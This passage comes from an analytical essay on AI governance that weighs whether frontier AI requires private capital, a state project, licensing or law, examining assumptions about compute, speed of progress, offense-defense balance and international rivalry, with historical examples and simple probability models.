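The speed of law-making also varies. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 but couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. If Ball's tenfold figure held throughout, a given ability would have become over 100,000 times cheaper over that period. Yet the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020, which runs to more than 300 pages, within a week. Legislatures can grant powers quickly when they are frightened, but they can't create a staff of experts in a week. Winter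 and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that recruiting such people and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for proof of danger will probably act too late.

Winter and Bullock also warn against making detailed rules too early. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home taping in the United States, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. The assumption that progress moves faster than law therefore holds fairly well for technical rules about models, but much less well for statutes that set up an agency, require disclosure or give a court the power to act.

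### Do dangerous abilities arrive before defences?

A better tool for finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more. In its simple models of both invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment favours attack at first and defence later.

A small example shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and that attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability *x*. The defender repairs what it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, so

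*chance of a break-in = 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))¹⁰*

If *x* is 1%, the chance is about 9%, because the attacker rarely finds anything. At 50% it is 94%. At 99% it falls back to about 9%, because the defender has repaired nearly everything. AI that moves both sides from 1% to 50% makes the world much more dangerous, and further progress makes it safer again.

There is some evidence that defenders can keep pace at finding flaws. In August 2025, in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. But a repair only helps people who install it, and many hospitals and factories run old software for years. The model's most optimistic assumption is that finding a flaw fixes it everywhere.

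The balance looks worse in biology. Scientists designed vaccines against Covid-19 within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise the first of the new mRNA vaccines until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time, and AI can speed them up much less than it can speed up design. The laboratory skill needed to make a pathogen slows attackers down too, but nobody knows how much AI will reduce that obstacle.

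This assumption is plausible for a period of unknown length, which may differ between kinds of danger. It is a good reason for a short delay that lets defenders use a model first, as Anthropic arranged with Mythos 5. The case for permanent licensing requires the stronger assumption that attackers will keep the advantage.

### Does rivalry punish a different path?

Allan Dafoe, who heads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has developed the most careful account of how rivalry can take away people's choices, which he explained in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. His account is a version of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society in ways people can do little to change.

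Many historians reject determinism because close study of an invention shows people arguing, choosing and running into dead ends. Dafoe accepts these findings but thinks determinism is more plausible over longer periods. A community can live however it chooses for a while, but eventually it needs resources and has to survive its neighbours. If one group gains power from a technology, the others must adopt it or lose ground. Technology only opens a door, he says, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". This competition supplies the kind of mechanism that Elster demanded of functional explanations. It can work without a war, since governments imagine defeat and adapt in advance.

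Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century. He says they gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them to stop making guns, until the country lost the technology. This is somewhat exaggerated, because lords kept armouries and farmers used guns against wild boar. But Japan did fall far behind in weapons, and it could do so safely because the sea protected it. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and demanded trade. Within 15 years the old government had fallen, and its successors began learning Western industry.

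The argument requires several conditions:

- The technology gives a large advantage to those who use it.
- Rivals can turn that advantage against those who refuse it.
- The refusers can't catch up in time once they see the danger.
- Nobody can enforce an agreement to hold back.

Even when all of these hold, competition selects for results, and more than one kind of institution may produce them. After 1853, Japan needed modern ships and guns. Its new government built shipyards and factories itself, then sold many of them to private owners in the 1880s. Rivalry determined which technology Japan needed, but not who should own it. An argument that rivalry makes private capital, or a state project, unavoidable must also assume that the alternative would lose.

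Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, give Dafoe some wider support. They argue that countries adopt new technology faster when competition between states is stronger, because leaders fear attack or coercion. But most states adopt technology that somebody else invented, so this is weaker evidence that a state must be the first to build something.

Analysts disagree about how far AI meets the conditions. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes about military AI, told Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race, since AI accounts for only about 1% of the American defence budget. But he expects rapid and dangerous adoption in cyberwarfare, where fighting already happens at machine speed. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation discusses the political scientist Jeffrey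 Ding, who thinks the contest will depend on which country is better at spreading AI through its economy over many decades. If Ding is right, a country that reached each new model six months late would lose little, provided its firms and schools used the models well. Aschenbrenner's view that a few months could decide a war depends on Ding being badly wrong.

States and scientists have sometimes held back useful technology. The pause in gene-splicing experiments in 1974 was short and cost little. Other cases lasted longer:

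- **Biological weapons.** President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banned such weapons in 1972. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and germs are hard to aim. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme, and the treaty had no inspectors to catch it.
- **The Swedish atomic bomb.** Sweden did years of research and could probably have built a bomb, but gave up the idea in the 1960s. It expected some protection from the American arsenal.
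- **Genetically modified crops.** The European Union has allowed almost none to grow on its land. Its farmers survive, partly behind subsidies and tariffs, and feed their animals on imported modified soya.

In each case, a substitute weapon, an informal protector or a tariff reduced the competition. The cases show that people don't always adopt whatever gives an advantage. They are less encouraging about AI, because rivals expect a large advantage from it and it has no obvious substitute. The Soviet cheating is the most worrying precedent because software is easier to hide than a germ factory, although large data centres are not easier to hide.

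AI companies have some room to act against their narrow interest. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admits that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer view of the company, but says the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Kaplan answered with Anthropic's figures within two weeks. But a company gives up far less by publishing a chart than by holding back a model, so the exchange is only slight evidence that rivals could agree to hold back models.

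### What happens to each claim if an assumption fails

The table shows how four claims that an institution is necessary would change if a given assumption were false. "Weakens" means the claim would lose a reason supporting it, and "reverses" means the assumption being false would be a reason against the institution.

| If this is false | Private capital | State project | Licensing | Positive law |
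|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress needs ever more computing power | Weakens greatly: donors could pay | Weakens: no giant clusters to merge | Weakens: officials lose their easiest way to find developers | Weakens for company finance; unchanged for oversight |
| Few can build frontier models | Weakens: small groups could do it | Weakens: merging the leaders no longer contains the technology | Reverses in part: it burdens the honest and misses the rest | Strengthens: reputation works badly among strangers |
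| Progress is too fast for law-making | Weakens: a public laboratory has time to learn | Weakens: regulation has time to work | Weakens: legislators can wait for evidence | Weakens for new legal infrastructure: ordinary statutes may do |
| Dangers arrive before defences | Unchanged | Weakens: no emergency calls for central command | Reverses: delay keeps good tools from defenders | Unchanged for companies; liability after harm does more |
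| Rivalry punishes a different path | Weakens: a slower laboratory can live on less | Reverses: a crash project could start a race | Easier to adopt, but voluntary limits could do more of the job | Weakens slightly: private agreements hold more easily |

The claim that frontier AI needs private capital depends most on the assumed cost of computing, while the claim that it needs a state project depends on nearly every assumption about AI development. The claim that it needs law depends least on these assumptions, mainly because courts and contracts are useful whether AI develops quickly or slowly.

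### If capability spreads cheaply

The assumption in the row about a small number of developers has opposing effects. Suppose a model able to help design a pathogen costs $1 billion to train today. At Ball's rate, a group with $10 million could train its own two years from now.

Private fortunes then matter much less for having this ability. The $137 million that OpenAI raised in donations would pay for 13 such models. Private fortunes still matter for staying at the frontier, where a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $5.8 billion in two years at recent growth rates. OpenAI's argument that it needs investors therefore holds if the outcome F is keeping up with rivals, but not if F is building a model as good as today's best.

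Licensing becomes less effective as more developers become able to build a dangerous model. If ten developers can build it and each has a 99% chance of obeying the law, there is a 90% chance that all of them obey (0.99¹⁰). With 1,000 developers, the chance is about 0.004%. The danger is at least as great, but the licence no longer controls it. A threshold low enough to cover every developer would include universities and start-ups, most of them harmless, and officials would have to find developers who no longer need a conspicuous data centre.

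Licensing frontier models would still give officials time to prepare. Ball describes the frontier as a preview of what many more people will soon be able to do, including people with bad intentions. In this example the preview lasts two years, which officials could use to stockpile protective equipment or require companies that make DNA to check their orders. But if somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model three months after the first one appears, the preview lasts only three months. A licence that covers selling a model but not publishing its weights would therefore fail to provide most of the intended preparation time.

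A state project would be in much the same position. It could reach the ability first and guard it well, but guarding its own copy would not stop other people from training theirs. Positive law would deal less with share sales and more with relations between strangers, such as who is responsible for an agent, what a laboratory supply company must check, and who pays when something goes wrong. The same change therefore undermines one functional necessity claim and strengthens another, so it is neither simply good nor simply bad for "regulation".

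### Acting on a forecast

Defenders of these claims reply that every policy rests on forecasts, including a policy of doing nothing. Winter and Bullock explicitly assume that there is a real possibility of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years, that its effects are deeply uncertain, that some government oversight will inevitably be needed, and that governments must build the capacity for it years in advance. They therefore conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend generously on expertise, information and flexible legal powers.

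They are right that waiting for certainty is itself a bet. How confident a government should be depends on what it wants to do. Let *p* be the probability that an assumption is true, *L* the net loss that acting would avoid if it is, and *A* the cost of acting if it is not. Acting makes sense when

*p > A / (A + L)*

If a registry would waste $20 million if the worry were groundless and save $2 billion if it were not (all figures here are invented), it is worthwhile when *p* is above about 1%. A state project that would waste $1 trillion or save $3 trillion is worthwhile only when *p* is above 25%. A developer or official who can't easily undo a decision should also add to *A* the value of the choices it closes off.

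Winter and Bullock take this reasoning rather far, writing that governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money and political capital to keep their options open. They regard harm to innovation as the only other serious drawback. But officials can misuse a flexible power, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic rested on disputed legal grounds. A decision to give officials a new power has to account for the harm they could do by misusing it.

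An assumption is firm enough to act on when several independent measures support it and the action would still be sensible if the numbers were off by a factor of two or three. The growth of laboratories' total computing power meets this test, so a government can reasonably require the owners of very large data centres to report their computing power, and review the rule every year or two. Neither the perplexity figures nor any particular date for superintelligence meets it yet. The perplexity figures come from one company's test on its own code and have at least two mundane explanations.

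Even a firm assumption about how AI will develop doesn't determine which institution is needed. Aschenbrenner, Ball, Amodei, and Winter and Bullock all expect AI to advance fast enough to strain ordinary regulation, but Aschenbrenner favors a government project, Ball favors competing private overseers, Amodei favors a legal limit on speed, and Winter and Bullock favor patient preparation.
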